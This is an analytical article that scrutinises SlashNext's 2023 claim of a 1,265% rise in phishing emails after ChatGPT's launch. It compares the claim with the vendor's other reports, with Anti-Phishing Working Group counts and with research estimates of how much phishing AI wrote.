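# SlashNext's claim that phishing emails rose 1,265% after ChatGPT's launch

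## What SlashNext counted and what it claimed

Phishing is the sending of deceptive messages, by email, text message or chat app, to get people to give up credentials, money or access. In credential phishing, the sender tries to collect usernames and passwords, usually by linking to a fake login page. In business email compromise (BEC), the sender poses as a colleague, executive or supplier and asks for a payment or confidential information. Text-based BEC contains no links or attachments, so the fraud depends entirely on how convincing the words are.

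OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, and it can easily write fluent business correspondence. That ability is one reason the launch mattered to people who work in email security. On 30 October 2023, the American email security company SlashNext reported that malicious phishing emails had risen 1,265% since the fourth quarter of 2022. Its chief executive, Patrick Harr, linked the rise to ChatGPT.

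The announcement claimed that phishing rose almost fourteenfold and that generative AI was the reason. Even if phishing rose that much, the increase might have had other causes, and criminals might have started using chatbots without sending more email. Judging either claim requires knowing what SlashNext counted.

SlashNext sold software that scans a customer's email, text messages and web messaging for malicious content. ITPro's *Varonis snaps up AI email security specialist SlashNext* reports that Atif Mushtaq, who had helped design malware detection at the security firm FireEye, founded the company in 2017. The data security company Varonis (2025) announced the acquisition on 2 September 2025, and ITPro cited reports of a price of up to $150 million. In 2023, SlashNext was therefore still an independent vendor with a commercial interest in a large number. That interest does not make the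 count wrong, but it is a reason to want the raw counts, and SlashNext did not publish the most important one, the count it started from.

### The data and the wording

The growth figures in SlashNext's report, *The State of Phishing 2023*, come from vendor telemetry, meaning the threats that SlashNext's own products detected at its customers. These customers were North American organisations with 500 to 200,000 users, and the data covered the fourth quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. In its press release, SlashNext (2023) described the material as "billions of threats", including links, malicious attachments and natural-language messages across email, mobile and browser channels. The company's researchers also looked at how criminals on the dark web were using chatbots.

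SlashNext also surveyed more than 300 cybersecurity professionals in April and May 2023. Of these, 77% said they had been targets of phishing and 46% said they had received a business email compromise (BEC) attack. SlashNext ran the survey only once, in the middle of the period it was studying, so the results cannot show a rise and do not support the 1,265% figure.

SlashNext drew four main figures from the telemetry: malicious phishing emails rose 1,265%, credential phishing rose 967%, phishing attacks averaged 31,000 a day, and 68% of all phishing emails were text-based business email compromise (BEC).

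SlashNext was imprecise about the period its percentages cover. Its list of findings describes the 1,265% as an increase "since Q4 2022", while a line under the release's headline labels the 967% "YoY", or year on year. A true year-on-year comparison would set the third quarter of 2023 against the third quarter of 2022, which lies outside the window. SlashNext most likely compared the last quarter of the window with the first, three quarters earlier. If so, about a third of the baseline period falls after ChatGPT's launch, because OpenAI released it sixty days into the 92-day quarter.

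The causal claim rests mainly on a statement by Harr in the release. Harr granted that there had been "some debate about the true influence of generative AI" on cybercrime, but said SlashNext knew from its own research that attackers were using tools like ChatGPT to help write BEC and other phishing messages. Harr also said that a rise in volume of "over 1,000% corresponding with the time frame in which ChatGPT was launched" was "not a coincidence", and that the company did not aim to "overstate or exaggerate" the threat.

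The report itself was worded more mildly. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023), a note by an analyst firm, quotes its key point, that AI chatbots "lowered the barriers to creating sophisticated BEC attacks" and improved malware. This describes what criminals can now do more easily, and it attributes no share of the 1,265% to AI. The analysts nevertheless took SlashNext to be calling ChatGPT and its malicious imitators "a significant contributing factor" in the rise. On the day of the release, SiliconANGLE's *SlashNext report uncovers 1,265% increase in phishing emails in a year* (2023) also said the tools had contributed to the increase. A weaker and a stronger version of the claim therefore circulated from the start. SlashNext did not publish an AI-written share, the fraction of malicious emails whose text a language model had produced, for either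 version.

### How many emails the rise amounts to

A 1,265% increase means the final level was 13.65 times the baseline, so 100 emails would become 1,365. By the same calculation, credential phishing reached 10.67 times its starting level, which means it grew more slowly than phishing email as a whole. If both percentages use the same baseline, the remaining phishing email, including text-based BEC, must have reached more than 13.65 times its starting level.

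If the daily average of 31,000 phishing emails was also the level at the end of the window, the missing baseline for late 2022 was roughly 2,300 a day (31,000 divided by 13.65).

If 31,000 is instead the average over all twelve months, which is how Osterman Research read it and the more natural sense of the words, the baseline depends on how volume grew between the first and last quarters. If it grew by the same ratio each quarter, each quarter would be 2.39 times the one before, because 2.39 cubed is 13.65. The four quarters would be 1, 2.39, 5.71 and 13.65 times the baseline, an average of 5.69. Dividing 31,000 by 5.69 gives a baseline of about 5,500 a day, and the last quarter would have averaged about 74,000 a day. If volume had grown by equal amounts each quarter, the baseline would be about 4,200 a day.

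These estimates are not SlashNext's own, and they assume that the 31,000 and the 1,265% measure the same thing. That is uncertain because SlashNext used "phishing attacks" for the daily average and both "emails" and "messages" for the increase. If the 31,000 included text messages, the email baseline was even lower.

Even with that uncertainty, the baseline looks small relative to the size of SlashNext's customers. At 2,300 a day, SlashNext would have detected about 210,000 phishing emails in the whole fourth quarter of 2022. A single campaign that sent one message to every user at an organisation of 200,000 people, the top of the size range SlashNext gave, would nearly equal that total. At 5,500 a day, the same campaign would account for two fifths of the quarter's detections. Nothing suggests that such a campaign took place, but a percentage that starts from a few thousand detections a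 day can change a lot for reasons specific to a few customers. SlashNext also did not disclose how many emails it had examined to find the phishing emails, as Osterman Research pointed out.

### The 45% rise in all attacks

In the same report, SlashNext put the rise in total malicious attacks at 45%, which is hard to reconcile with the 1,265% figure.

If there were 100 attacks of all kinds at the start, and the 45% rise covers the same period and the same set of detections, there were 145 at the end. Phishing emails are part of that total, so there were at most 145 of them. A 1,265% rise means the number was multiplied by 13.65, so there were at most 10.6 phishing emails at the start, or about 11% of all attacks. Even that share is possible only if every attack at the end was a phishing email. The table shows some less extreme cases.

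| Phishing emails as a share of all attacks at the end | Their share at the start | Change in all other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 33.5% | 3.6% | none |
| 50% | 5.3% | down 23% |
| 80% | 8.5% | down 68% |
| 100% | 10.6% | down 100% |

If phishing emails made up 80% of SlashNext's detections by the autumn of 2023, its other detections had fallen by about two thirds in under a year. That is hard to reconcile with Harr's remark in the release that mobile-based and multi-stage attacks were growing. If other attacks at least held steady overall, phishing emails were no more than about a third of detections at the end and 3.6% at the start. Both cases are possible, and products that monitor phones and browsers as well as inboxes may well record many more bad links than bad emails. But then the 1,265% rise was in a category that made up a tiny share of SlashNext's own data when the count began.

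The comparison holds only if both figures cover the same period and use the same base, and SlashNext did not define the base of the 45% in the report. It may be the previous annual report. In an interview on the 2022 edition, Enterprise Security Tech's *First Half of 2022 Brought a 61% Increase*, Harr said that SlashNext had compared its results with those of its 2021 report. If the 45% was also a comparison with the previous report, the two figures do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. A reader who wanted to know how much more dangerous the year had been would still have had little basis for choosing between 45% and 1,265%.

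### The count of 2022

The attack count in the 2022 edition is hard to reconcile with the one SlashNext gave a year later. On 26 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT came out, SlashNext (2022) announced that it had found more than 255 million attacks in six months, a rate 61% higher than in 2021. That is about 1.4 million a day, or about 45 times the average of 31,000 a day that the company gave a year later.

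The gap is wider when the 2022 rate is compared with the estimated baseline for the fourth quarter of 2022. The 2022 rate is between 250 and 600 times as high. If SlashNext had counted the same thing in both years, phishing would have fallen by more than 99% in the months before ChatGPT appeared, and a 1,265% rise would have recovered only a small fraction of that loss. SlashNext reported no such fall, so the unit it counted must have changed.

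The earlier measure is only partly clear. According to VentureBeat, the 255 million came from a sample of threats that SlashNext's products had detected among more than a billion links, attachments and natural-language messages scanned in email, mobile and browser channels. That count covers far more than email, and it may include each malicious link separately, whereas a count of phishing emails would count messages. The "billions of threats" in the 2023 release probably used the same broader unit, since 31,000 a day is only about 11 million a year.

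The 2022 figures therefore cannot be used as an earlier point in the same series. That series covers four quarters, the first of which includes ChatGPT's launch, so nobody outside the company can tell from the published numbers whether phishing emails to SlashNext's customers were already rising steeply in the summer of 2022. The earlier 61% figure does show that the company was reporting fast growth before ChatGPT launched. Harr was already speaking then of criminals "using automation and AI techniques".

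### The update of May 2024

In a mid-year assessment published on 22 May 2024, SlashNext (2024) reported a 341% increase in malicious email and messaging threats "in the last six months alone", on top of an 856% increase "over the prior 12 months". The company also said that malicious phishing messages had increased by 4,151% since the launch of ChatGPT.

The 856% and 341% increases seem to cover consecutive periods in one series, twelve months from the fourth quarter of 2022 and then the next six. An increase of 856% is a factor of 9.56, and an increase of 341% is a factor of 4.41. Multiplied, they make 42.2, close to the factor of 42.5 for the 4,151% increase. MediaPost (2024), a marketing trade outlet, reported that the six months ended in March 2024, which means they would have begun just where the 2023 report stopped.

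If so, SlashNext had two different figures for the same year, 856% and 1,265%. A 1,265% rise followed by the later 341% rise would make a total rise of about 5,900% since ChatGPT's launch, not 4,151%.

This is an inference, because SlashNext's release does not date the three percentages, and journalists read the 856% differently. SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI services have driven a huge surge in phishing attacks* (2024) treated it as the increase over the latest twelve months, which would run to the spring of 2024 and overlap with the period covered by the 341%. MediaPost wrote "compared to the prior 12 months", which could mean either. If the periods overlap, the product of 4.41 and 9.56 has no meaning, and its closeness to 42.5 is a coincidence.

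The discrepancy with the 2023 report does not depend on that choice, because it remains when the 856% is left out. Dividing the total factor of 42.5 by the factor of 4.41 for the last six months gives 9.6, an increase of about 864% by the end of September 2023, which is again well short of 1,265%. This calculation assumes only that the 4,151% and the 341% belong to the same series, that the total starts from the same quarter as before, and that the six months directly follow the period covered by the 2023 report.

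The 2024 percentages could be lower for innocent reasons. They cover "email and messaging threats", a wider class than phishing emails, which may include slower-growing text messages. SlashNext may also have revised its data, or moved the starting point from the fourth quarter as a whole to the weeks after the launch. These explanations would not show that the 2023 figure was false, but they would mean that it depended on choices of category and starting date that moved the result by some 400 percentage points.

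SlashNext made a stronger causal claim in its 2024 release. Harr had earlier said that the timing coincided, but the company now described the increase as "fueled by AI-generated attacks". It again did not report what share of the messages AI had written.

### The changing mix of attacks

The kinds of phishing that SlashNext reported also changed between editions, by amounts that seem too large for changes in criminal behaviour alone to explain. In 2022 the company classed 76% of threats across all channels as targeted credential harvesting. In 2023 it classed 68% of phishing emails as text-based BEC, which leaves at most 32% for emails with a link or an attachment, as credential phishing usually has. Because the first share covers all channels and the second covers only email, comparing them does not measure how much phishing changed. But BEC is the type of phishing for which a writing tool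 seems most useful, so its dominance in the 2023 data made a connection to ChatGPT more plausible than a surge in fake login pages would have.

BEC's dominance did not last in SlashNext's own figures. In its 2024 update, SlashNext reported that over six months BEC had grown 29% and credential phishing 217%, while threats as a whole had grown 341%. Some other category must therefore have grown faster than the total, possibly attacks that hide a link in a QR code, which had reached 11% of malicious emails. If BEC really had been 68% of the total at the start of those six months, its share would have fallen to about 20% by the end.

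SlashNext's last annual report before the sale used yet another measure. The sentences quoted from it in KnowBe4's *Credential Phishing Increased by 703% in H2 2024* give attacks per 1,000 mailboxes each week, a rate that does not rise merely because the vendor gains customers. CIO Influence's *SlashNext’s 2024 Phishing Intelligence Report Shows Credential Phishing Attacks Increased* lists a 202% rise in email-based threats in the second half of 2024, along with rises of 703% in credential phishing and 141% in social engineering, which means manipulating people into acting against their own interest. The 202% and 703% figures reappear, with some of the same sentences, in the *State of Phishing Report*, which SlashNext's new owner, Varonis, issued as a first edition with an outlook for 2026.

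Varonis described BEC as "a small percentage of the total attack volume" and malicious links as the main vector, followed closely by text-based attacks. It treated BEC as one of several kinds of social engineering, alongside fake loan offers and bogus requests for quotes. The difference from SlashNext's 68% may therefore be partly due to definitions, if SlashNext in 2023 counted every fraudulent email without a link or an attachment as BEC.

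## Whether the report shows that ChatGPT caused the rise

SlashNext argued mainly from timing. Its products detected far more phishing emails after ChatGPT's launch than before, and its researchers saw criminals discussing and using chatbots. SlashNext concluded that chatbots had contributed to the increase.

Chatbots almost certainly contributed to the rise, since some criminals did use them and some of their emails presumably reached SlashNext's customers. It is unclear whether chatbots account for most of the 1,265% or only a small part of it. Nobody appears to have published a detailed rebuttal of the figure. The closest are a few sentences in American Banker's *Fraudsters have a new use for generative AI* and the short note by Osterman Research, so the case against the causal claim has to rely mostly on SlashNext's own text.

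### The evidence that criminals used chatbots

SlashNext had found threads on criminal forums about using ChatGPT to polish fraudulent emails, which would most help people writing in a second language. In July 2023 it also reported on a tool named WormGPT. SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom 'WormGPT' for business email compromise attacks* (2023) described the tool as a custom-built "black hat" alternative to ChatGPT, first developed in 2021, that criminals used to write persuasive, personalised emails.

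There is also a sensible economic reason to expect an effect. American Banker quoted the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who argued that scams run by humans are limited by the labour of persuading respondents to send money, not by how many people answer the first email. He expected language models to take over that labour, so that a single scammer could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once.

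This is a good argument for expecting more fraud, but a weaker one for expecting fourteen times as many phishing emails, because it concerns the conversation after the first reply, and first emails were already easy to send in bulk. Easier conversations might make it worthwhile for scammers to contact more people, so the volume of emails could rise too, but we can't tell from this argument by how much.

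WormGPT shows that somebody was offering criminals a chatbot, but not how many of them used it or how much email they sent. SlashNext reported the tool only eleven weeks before the end of the year it measured, and WormGPT was not ChatGPT. Later research on the criminal underground gives some reason to doubt that such tools mattered much. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) describes an earlier study of 160 forum threads, which found that criminals mostly tried to use mainstream chatbots or get round their safeguards, and had very little success adopting custom-made criminal ones. The 2026 paper's own findings agree, and it describes much of the underground as sceptical.

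*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) tracked discussion on Dread, a dark-web forum, across six stages of fraud. Most of the talk about AI was in the stage the study calls "capability". The two stages in which criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money had only 8 mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events. The first came 18 months after ChatGPT's launch, well after SlashNext's data ended. The study concludes that its findings only partly support the common view that generative AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime. That view was also the key point of SlashNext's report.

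Forum posts are an imperfect guide to what criminals do. Someone who uses ChatGPT to tidy up an email has no need to post about it, and drafting an email may well count as preparation, where the study did find routine use of AI. The forum research is therefore consistent with fraudsters using chatbots as ordinary office tools, but it gives little support to the idea that chatbots set off a surge in phishing.

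### How many of the emails AI wrote

SlashNext could have answered much of this question by estimating what share of the emails it caught were written by AI, but it did not. American Banker noted at the time that it was unclear how many of the emails people had written by hand and how many came from legitimate or malicious language models.

For ChatGPT to have caused the rise, AI would have to have written a large share of the phishing emails. If phishing emails rose from 100 to 1,365, AI would have to have written at least 633 of the final 1,365, or 46%, to account for half of the increase. If AI wrote 5% of them, it could account for at most 68 of the 1,265 added emails.

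Even if AI wrote a large share of phishing emails, that would not show that ChatGPT caused the rise. A criminal who used to copy an old template could now ask a chatbot for a new one without sending any more email than before. Researchers later estimated the share of AI-written messages in other collections of email, but those estimates have the same limitation.

SlashNext's statements from early in the period leave it unclear how common such emails were. On 28 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, the company released a detector designed to catch them. Security Boulevard's *SlashNext Employs Generative AI to Combat Cybersecurity Threats* (2023), reporting Harr's account of the detector's purpose, referred to attacks that criminals "are expected to launch". The company's announcement, carried in CIO Influence's *SlashNext Launches Industry's First Generative AI Solution for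 Email Security*, said researchers were warning of AI "already being used maliciously" to automate thousands of tailored messages. Neither article estimated how many such emails were being sent.

### What the timing can show

A rise that follows an event is better evidence that the event caused it if nothing similar was happening before. SlashNext's series has no earlier trend to compare with, but the company had reported a 61% rise in attacks before the launch. In the interview about the 2022 data with Enterprise Security Tech, Harr attributed that rise to a fall in the effort needed for personalised attacks, which he said was "decreasing dramatically" because criminals used automation and machine learning, for instance to match data and build detailed lists of targets. SlashNext later gave a similar explanation for ChatGPT's effect.

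The 2023 report also gives an explanation that does not involve AI for one of its two largest increases, the 967% rise in credential phishing. It attributes that rise mostly to demand for stolen passwords from ransomware groups, which can use them to break into an organisation, lock its files and demand payment. If that is right, a more than tenfold rise can coincide with ChatGPT's launch and have another main cause. Chatbots may have helped to meet the demand, but phishing might have grown a great deal without them. Harr acknowledged part of this when he told the news site Decrypt that the rise was "partly driven" by attacks growing in general.

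SlashNext's later figures suggest that malicious messages climbed over time rather than jumping suddenly at ChatGPT's launch. If the 856% in the May 2024 update covers the latest twelve months, as SiliconANGLE assumed, malicious messages were at about 4.4 times their starting level in the spring of 2023 (42.5 divided by 9.56), about 9.6 times in the autumn and 42.5 times in the spring of 2024. This pattern could result from criminals gradually learning to use chatbots, or from SlashNext, a young company, gaining customers.

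SlashNext also offered no comparison group, such as organisations or types of phishing that chatbots should have affected less. Data from another security firm, Darktrace, provide a rough comparison for the first months after ChatGPT's launch. In April 2023, Heinemeyer wrote in *Cyber Security Threats* that the number of email attacks on Darktrace's customers had "remained steady since ChatGPT's release", although fewer relied on malicious links and their text had become longer and more complex. The two firms had different customers and may count attacks differently, but a large, general increase in chatbot-written email attacks should have appeared in both firms' data.

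Heinemeyer nevertheless argued from timing, much as Harr did. Darktrace had found a 135% increase between January and February 2023 in what it called novel social engineering attacks (emails whose language differed strongly from that of other phishing), and Heinemeyer linked this to the spread of ChatGPT. SlashNext therefore connected ChatGPT with a surge in volume, while Darktrace connected it with a change of style at a time when volume stayed flat. Because the timing fits both accounts, it is weak evidence for either.

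### How detections can rise without more phishing

The number of phishing emails a vendor detects is the number of mailboxes it protects, multiplied by the average number of phishing emails that reach each mailbox and the fraction of those emails its software identifies as phishing. Only the number of phishing emails per mailbox reflects criminals' activity. SlashNext published the growth in total detections but none of these three figures.

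Osterman Research did not know how much email SlashNext had scanned, so it assumed 1% of the about 350 billion emails sent worldwide each day. On that assumption, SlashNext's 31,000 phishing attacks a day would be 0.000886% of the email it scanned. Nobody can turn the 1,265% into a change in the rate of phishing without knowing how much email SlashNext actually scanned, including in late 2022.

The number of mailboxes SlashNext protected could easily have grown. The company launched its email protection for Microsoft 365 on 9 March 2022, less than seven months before the baseline quarter began (SlashNext, 2022). VentureBeat's *SlashNext launches anti-phishing solution for Microsoft 365* reported that it had raised $26 million in October 2021. In February 2023 it joined an association of security companies that work with Microsoft, according to MSSP Alert, which also described a programme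 that let other firms build SlashNext's platform into their own services. Harr spoke in the 2023 release of "a significant uptick in customers looking for mobile and multi-channel protections", which describes demand more than sales. SlashNext does not appear to have published how many customers or mailboxes it gained that year, or whether it adjusted for them.

SlashNext also changed how it detected phishing. On 28 February 2023 it launched Generative HumanAI, which generates thousands of variants of a known attack and looks for similar messages in employees' inboxes. SiliconANGLE's *SlashNext debuts generative AI tool for detecting phishing emails* (2023) explained that the product also learns the writing styles of a customer's staff and suppliers and looks for messages that break the pattern. SlashNext aimed it at business email compromise (BEC), which made up 68% of the phishing emails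 in its report. The launch came after the baseline quarter ended and before the last quarter began.

If text-based BEC was 68% of real phishing throughout, and SlashNext had missed all of it before, the old software would have caught 32 of every 100 phishing emails and the new software all 100. Detections would then have multiplied by about 3.1 (100 divided by 32) without criminals sending anything more. That is the largest effect the change in software could have had. It would be a serious distortion, but SlashNext reported a factor of 13.65, so a factor of about 4.4 would still need another explanation.

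The new detector's true effect on the count was probably much smaller. In March 2022, SlashNext was already listing BEC among the threats its email product stopped, and when it announced the new detector, it claimed a 99.9% detection rate for the existing software. If that rate was accurate, the detector could have added almost nothing to the count, and its purpose was, as SlashNext said, to keep the rate high as attackers took up AI. If the old software missed a good deal of BEC, some of the 1,265% rise came from better detection. A BEC detector also should have little effect on the count of credential phishing, which still rose 967%.

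However, more mailboxes and better detection would multiply each other's effect. The table shows how much phishing per mailbox would need to have grown to produce SlashNext's 13.65-fold rise, for different amounts of customer growth.

| Protected mailboxes | Growth in phishing per mailbox, if detection did not improve | The same, if the detector had its largest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 13.65 times | 4.4 times |
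| Doubled | 6.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Tripled | 4.6 times | 1.5 times |
| Grew 4.4 times | 3.1 times | None |

The bottom right corner is an extreme case, and the rise in credential phishing is evidence against it. Even if the number of mailboxes had grown to 4.4 times its earlier level, a tenfold rise in credential phishing would still mean 2.4 times as much per mailbox. Some real increase in phishing therefore seems likely. But moderate growth in customers, which is common for a new product, could reduce a fourteenfold rise to a fivefold or sevenfold rise per mailbox.

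A vendor can also raise its count by changing what it calls phishing. If it files a bogus loan offer as spam in one quarter and as BEC in the next, its phishing total rises even though nobody has sent more emails. SlashNext's release does not define "malicious phishing emails", and the company used different units in different announcements. In February 2023 it said it analysed 700,000 new threats a day, more than twenty times the 31,000 attacks a day it reported that October. These figures do not conflict, because the larger one came at least partly from automated crawlers. There is no evidence that SlashNext changed its definition during the measured year, but readers cannot check this without a published definition.

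### SlashNext's commercial interest

SlashNext was selling a remedy for the threat it described. When it launched the February detector, Harr called it "the only effective prevention", and the company said it had been developing the product for over two years, so it had a commercial stake in AI-written phishing well before ChatGPT came out. *WormGPT* (Kelley, 2023), SlashNext's blog post about that tool, ends by offering readers a product demonstration, and so does the release announcing the 1,265% rise. SlashNext (2024) also used the percentage to promote a filter for spam and other unwanted email, launched on 1 May 2024, as Digital IT News' *Spam and Graymail Detection Established by SlashNext Powered by GenAI* shows.

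Harr may well be sincere in saying that the company did not aim to exaggerate. Darktrace had a similar product to sell and still reported that attacks on its customers had not increased, so a commercial motive does not determine what a vendor will report. But that motive does make it harder to trust the parts of the calculation that SlashNext did not disclose.

### What would have supported the causal claim

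Research on phishing during the Covid-19 pandemic shows that findings can depend heavily on what is measured. *Scam Pandemic* (2021) found no significant increase in the number of phishing sites reported to two major clearinghouses during the outbreak. It then used data from an organisation that phishers commonly target, and found that visits by potential victims to phishing sites had risen substantially in March and April, and that the organisation's users had reported more phishing emails. The researchers concluded that criminals had sent more spam and reached record numbers of victims. They could conclude this because the two separate kinds of evidence agreed and they could explain why the number of reported sites had stayed flat.

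SlashNext could have done something similar. It could have published monthly detections per 1,000 mailboxes from the start of 2022 for a fixed group of customers. It could have estimated the share of phishing emails written by AI and tested its method on emails from before ChatGPT, where nearly every "AI-written" result would be a false alarm. It could also have compared phishing that depends on good writing with phishing that hardly needs any, such as a QR code with a line of text. If chatbots drove the growth, the first kind should have grown much faster among the same customers.

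SlashNext's published figures allow a crude comparison between the growth of text-based business email compromise (BEC) and that of credential phishing. BEC seems to have grown faster in the 2023 data, as would be expected if chatbots caused the rise, but it fell far behind in the 2024 update.

The simplest way to measure the new detector's effect would have been to run it on emails from late 2022. SlashNext may not have been able to do that, because it had promised customers of its Microsoft 365 product that their data was "never stored on disk". Running the old and new detectors side by side for a few weeks in March 2023 would not have required stored emails.

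## What other measurements of phishing show

Other organisations were counting phishing over the same months as SlashNext, and researchers have since estimated how much of it AI wrote.

### The volume of phishing in 2023

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), a non-profit association with more than 2,200 member organisations, publishes quarterly figures on phishing, based on emails and web addresses that its members and the public send in. It counts each separate phishing site behind these reports as one "attack", even if a criminal sends out thousands of customised links to it. It also counts the different subject lines among the reported emails, which it started calling "campaigns" in 2023, and treats that number as a rough proxy for the amount of phishing. Neither figure measures how many phishing emails reached inboxes.

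APWG has published two different totals for the fourth quarter of 2022, SlashNext's baseline quarter. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* gives 1,350,037 attacks, while *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2023* gives 888,585. The higher figure is correct, as it is the exact sum of the three monthly counts in the earlier report. The later report also ranks the second quarter of 2023, with 1,286,208 attacks, as the third-highest quarter ever, but that quarter would have ranked second if the lower figure were correct. APWG did not later revise the total either, since in February 2024 it still put the whole of 2022 at 4.7 million attacks, and the lower figure would make that about 4.3 million.

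The figure of 888,585 may belong to the fourth quarter of 2021, when monthly totals were around 300,000. APWG's reports contain date errors. For example, the report for the fourth quarter of 2022 is dated May 2022, before that quarter began.

| Quarter | Phishing sites ("attacks") | Different subject lines, monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 1,350,037 | 84,274 |
| Q1 2023 | 1,624,144 | more than 40,000 |
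| Q2 2023 | 1,286,208 | 31,470 |
| Q3 2023 | 999,956 | 31,337 |
| Q4 2023 | 1,077,501 | 22,671 |

The number of phishing sites counted by APWG fell by 26% from the first quarter of SlashNext's window to the last. The count reached a record in the first quarter of 2023, but that was only 20% higher than in the quarter before. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* (2023) puts the drop from that record to the third quarter at 37.5%, although its totals give 38.4%.

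Part of the fall came from the loss of a source of free domain names, rather than from a change in how much email criminals were sending. Freenom, which gave away domain names ending in .tk and four other country codes, stopped doing so in January 2023. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024), Freenom domains had accounted for 14% of phishing attacks worldwide in past years, and phishers used up their remaining stock by the middle of 2023. If 14% of the sites in late 2022 were on Freenom domains, about 1.16 million were on other domains. The total for the third quarter of 2023 is still 14% below that.

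The number of phishing subject lines fell more steeply than the number of phishing sites. The figures for the fourth quarter of 2022 exaggerate the drop, because people sent APWG unusually many emails that quarter, with a record 101,104 subject lines in October. But the number also fell within 2023, from over 40,000 a month in the first quarter to about 32,000 by the third. Chatbots make it easy to reword a message many times, so a surge of chatbot-written phishing should have produced more subject lines.

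APWG also cites two other observers. The Cybercrime Information Center, which pools phishing data from several sources, saw phishing peak in late 2022 and January 2023 and then return to mid-2022 levels. OpSec Security, an APWG member, saw fraud decline from the first quarter of 2023 to the second and then hold steady.

None of this refutes SlashNext's count, because ten emails or ten million can lead to the same phishing site, and SlashNext's customers were North American organisations whose experience may have been unusual. APWG's site count also misses text-based BEC, which involves no site and made up 68% of SlashNext's phishing emails. The fairer comparison is with credential phishing, which SlashNext said had risen 967%. If credential phishing had risen that much everywhere while the number of sites fell by 26%, the average site would have needed about 14 times as many emails leading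 to it as before. That could happen at a few companies, but it is hard to believe of phishing in general, especially as people were also reporting fewer emails to APWG.

For BEC, APWG relies on the security company Fortra, whose figures vary widely from quarter to quarter. BEC emails asking for a wire transfer fell by 64% between the third and fourth quarters of 2022, so a count starting in the fourth quarter would start from a low point, but these emails were only about 1% of the BEC that Fortra saw. A bigger swing came from "hybrid vishing", in which an email announces a bogus charge and gives a phone number to call. It made up 5% of the scam emails Fortra tracked in the second quarter of 2023, 44% in the third and 6% in the fourth. Such an email needs no link, and SlashNext may well have counted it as text-based BEC. A surge in this one scam could therefore have greatly increased SlashNext's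 count for its final quarter, whether or not scammers were using AI.

Complaints to the FBI are another, cruder measure of phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) puts phishing complaints at about 115,000 in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023, or 2.6 times as many after four years. Most people who receive a phishing email never complain to the FBI, so emails could have increased faster than complaints. But a general fourteenfold rise in emails within a year should have produced a larger increase in complaints.

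### How much phishing AI wrote

Emails don't reliably record whether a person or a language model wrote them, so researchers have to infer this from the text. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) does this for hundreds of thousands of spam and BEC emails that the security company Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, used three methods of detecting AI-written text. They measured each method's false alarms on emails from before ChatGPT's launch, and measured how many AI-written emails it missed by testing it on emails they had generated with language models.

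To illustrate such a calibration with invented numbers, suppose a detector flags 2% of emails from before ChatGPT, 80% of emails known to be AI-written, and 12% of emails from some later month. The AI-written share for that month is then (12 − 2) / (80 − 2), or about 13%.

The weak point is the assumption that the error rates stay the same. If human writers have picked up the style of chatbots, or use grammar software that has, the false-alarm rate might now be 5%, and the same 12% would mean a share of only 9%. Newer models may write text that the detector misses more often, which would raise the estimate. It is also unclear how to classify an email that a person drafted and a chatbot corrected.

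Using their most precise method, Hao and colleagues estimated that AI had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise (BEC) messages by April 2025. Spam is any unsolicited bulk email, so the 51% is not a figure for phishing. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the AI-written share of spam rose gradually until early 2024 and then shot up that March, about six months after the period SlashNext measured ended. DIGIT puts the share for BEC at just above a tenth in July 2023.

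That last number is the most useful for judging SlashNext's claim, because it comes from the right months and from the type of phishing that dominated SlashNext's data. Suppose AI wrote 10% of SlashNext's phishing emails in the third quarter of 2023, and criminals would have sent none of those emails without it. AI would then account for at most 11% of the rise (137 of every 1,265 added emails). Barracuda and SlashNext have different customers, and the detectors miss some AI-written text, so the true share may have been higher. But AI would have had to write 46% of the emails, more than four times the assumed share, to explain half of the rise.

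The content of the emails suggests that AI often replaced human writing and did not always increase the number of emails. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors than the others, but were no more urgent in tone. Attackers also seemed to be testing reworded versions of the same message to see which got past filters, and that could add some emails. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), Hao describes the main use of AI as improving the quality of emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

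### Vendor figures from 2025 and 2026

Security vendors have since published both much higher and much lower estimates. Hoxhunt, which trains employees to recognise phishing, reported a 14-fold surge in AI-generated phishing at the end of 2025 (Baker and Cartier, 2026, *Phishing Trends Report*). KnowBe4, which sells similar training as well as email security, found AI in nearly 86% of phishing campaigns, according to The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026).

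| Source | What it examined | What counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam and BEC that Barracuda detected | Wording typical of a language model | 51% of spam and 14% of BEC in April 2025 |
| Baker and Cartier | Samples of emails that got past filters and that users reported | Clues in the wording, design and code of the email or landing page | Under 5% for most of 2025, 56% in December, 40% in January 2026 |
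| The Register, on KnowBe4 | Campaigns that KnowBe4 picked up | "Some sort of use of AI" | 80% in 2024, 84% in 2025, nearly 86% in the latest six months |

Estimates of the AI-written share for 2025 were under 5%, 14%, 51% and 84%, depending on who was counting and what they counted. Hoxhunt's analysts looked for signs such as emojis, rounded buttons, boxes with a thick left border, and labels like "Main Content" left in the code. These are features of a template, and thousands of emails can share one template. A change in a few popular phishing kits might therefore be enough to raise the share from 4% to 56% in a month, though the November sample was also smaller than the later ones. Hoxhunt's "14x" is 56 divided by 4, the increase in the AI-written share. Its similarity to SlashNext's factor of 13.65 is a coincidence, since that factor describes the number of emails.

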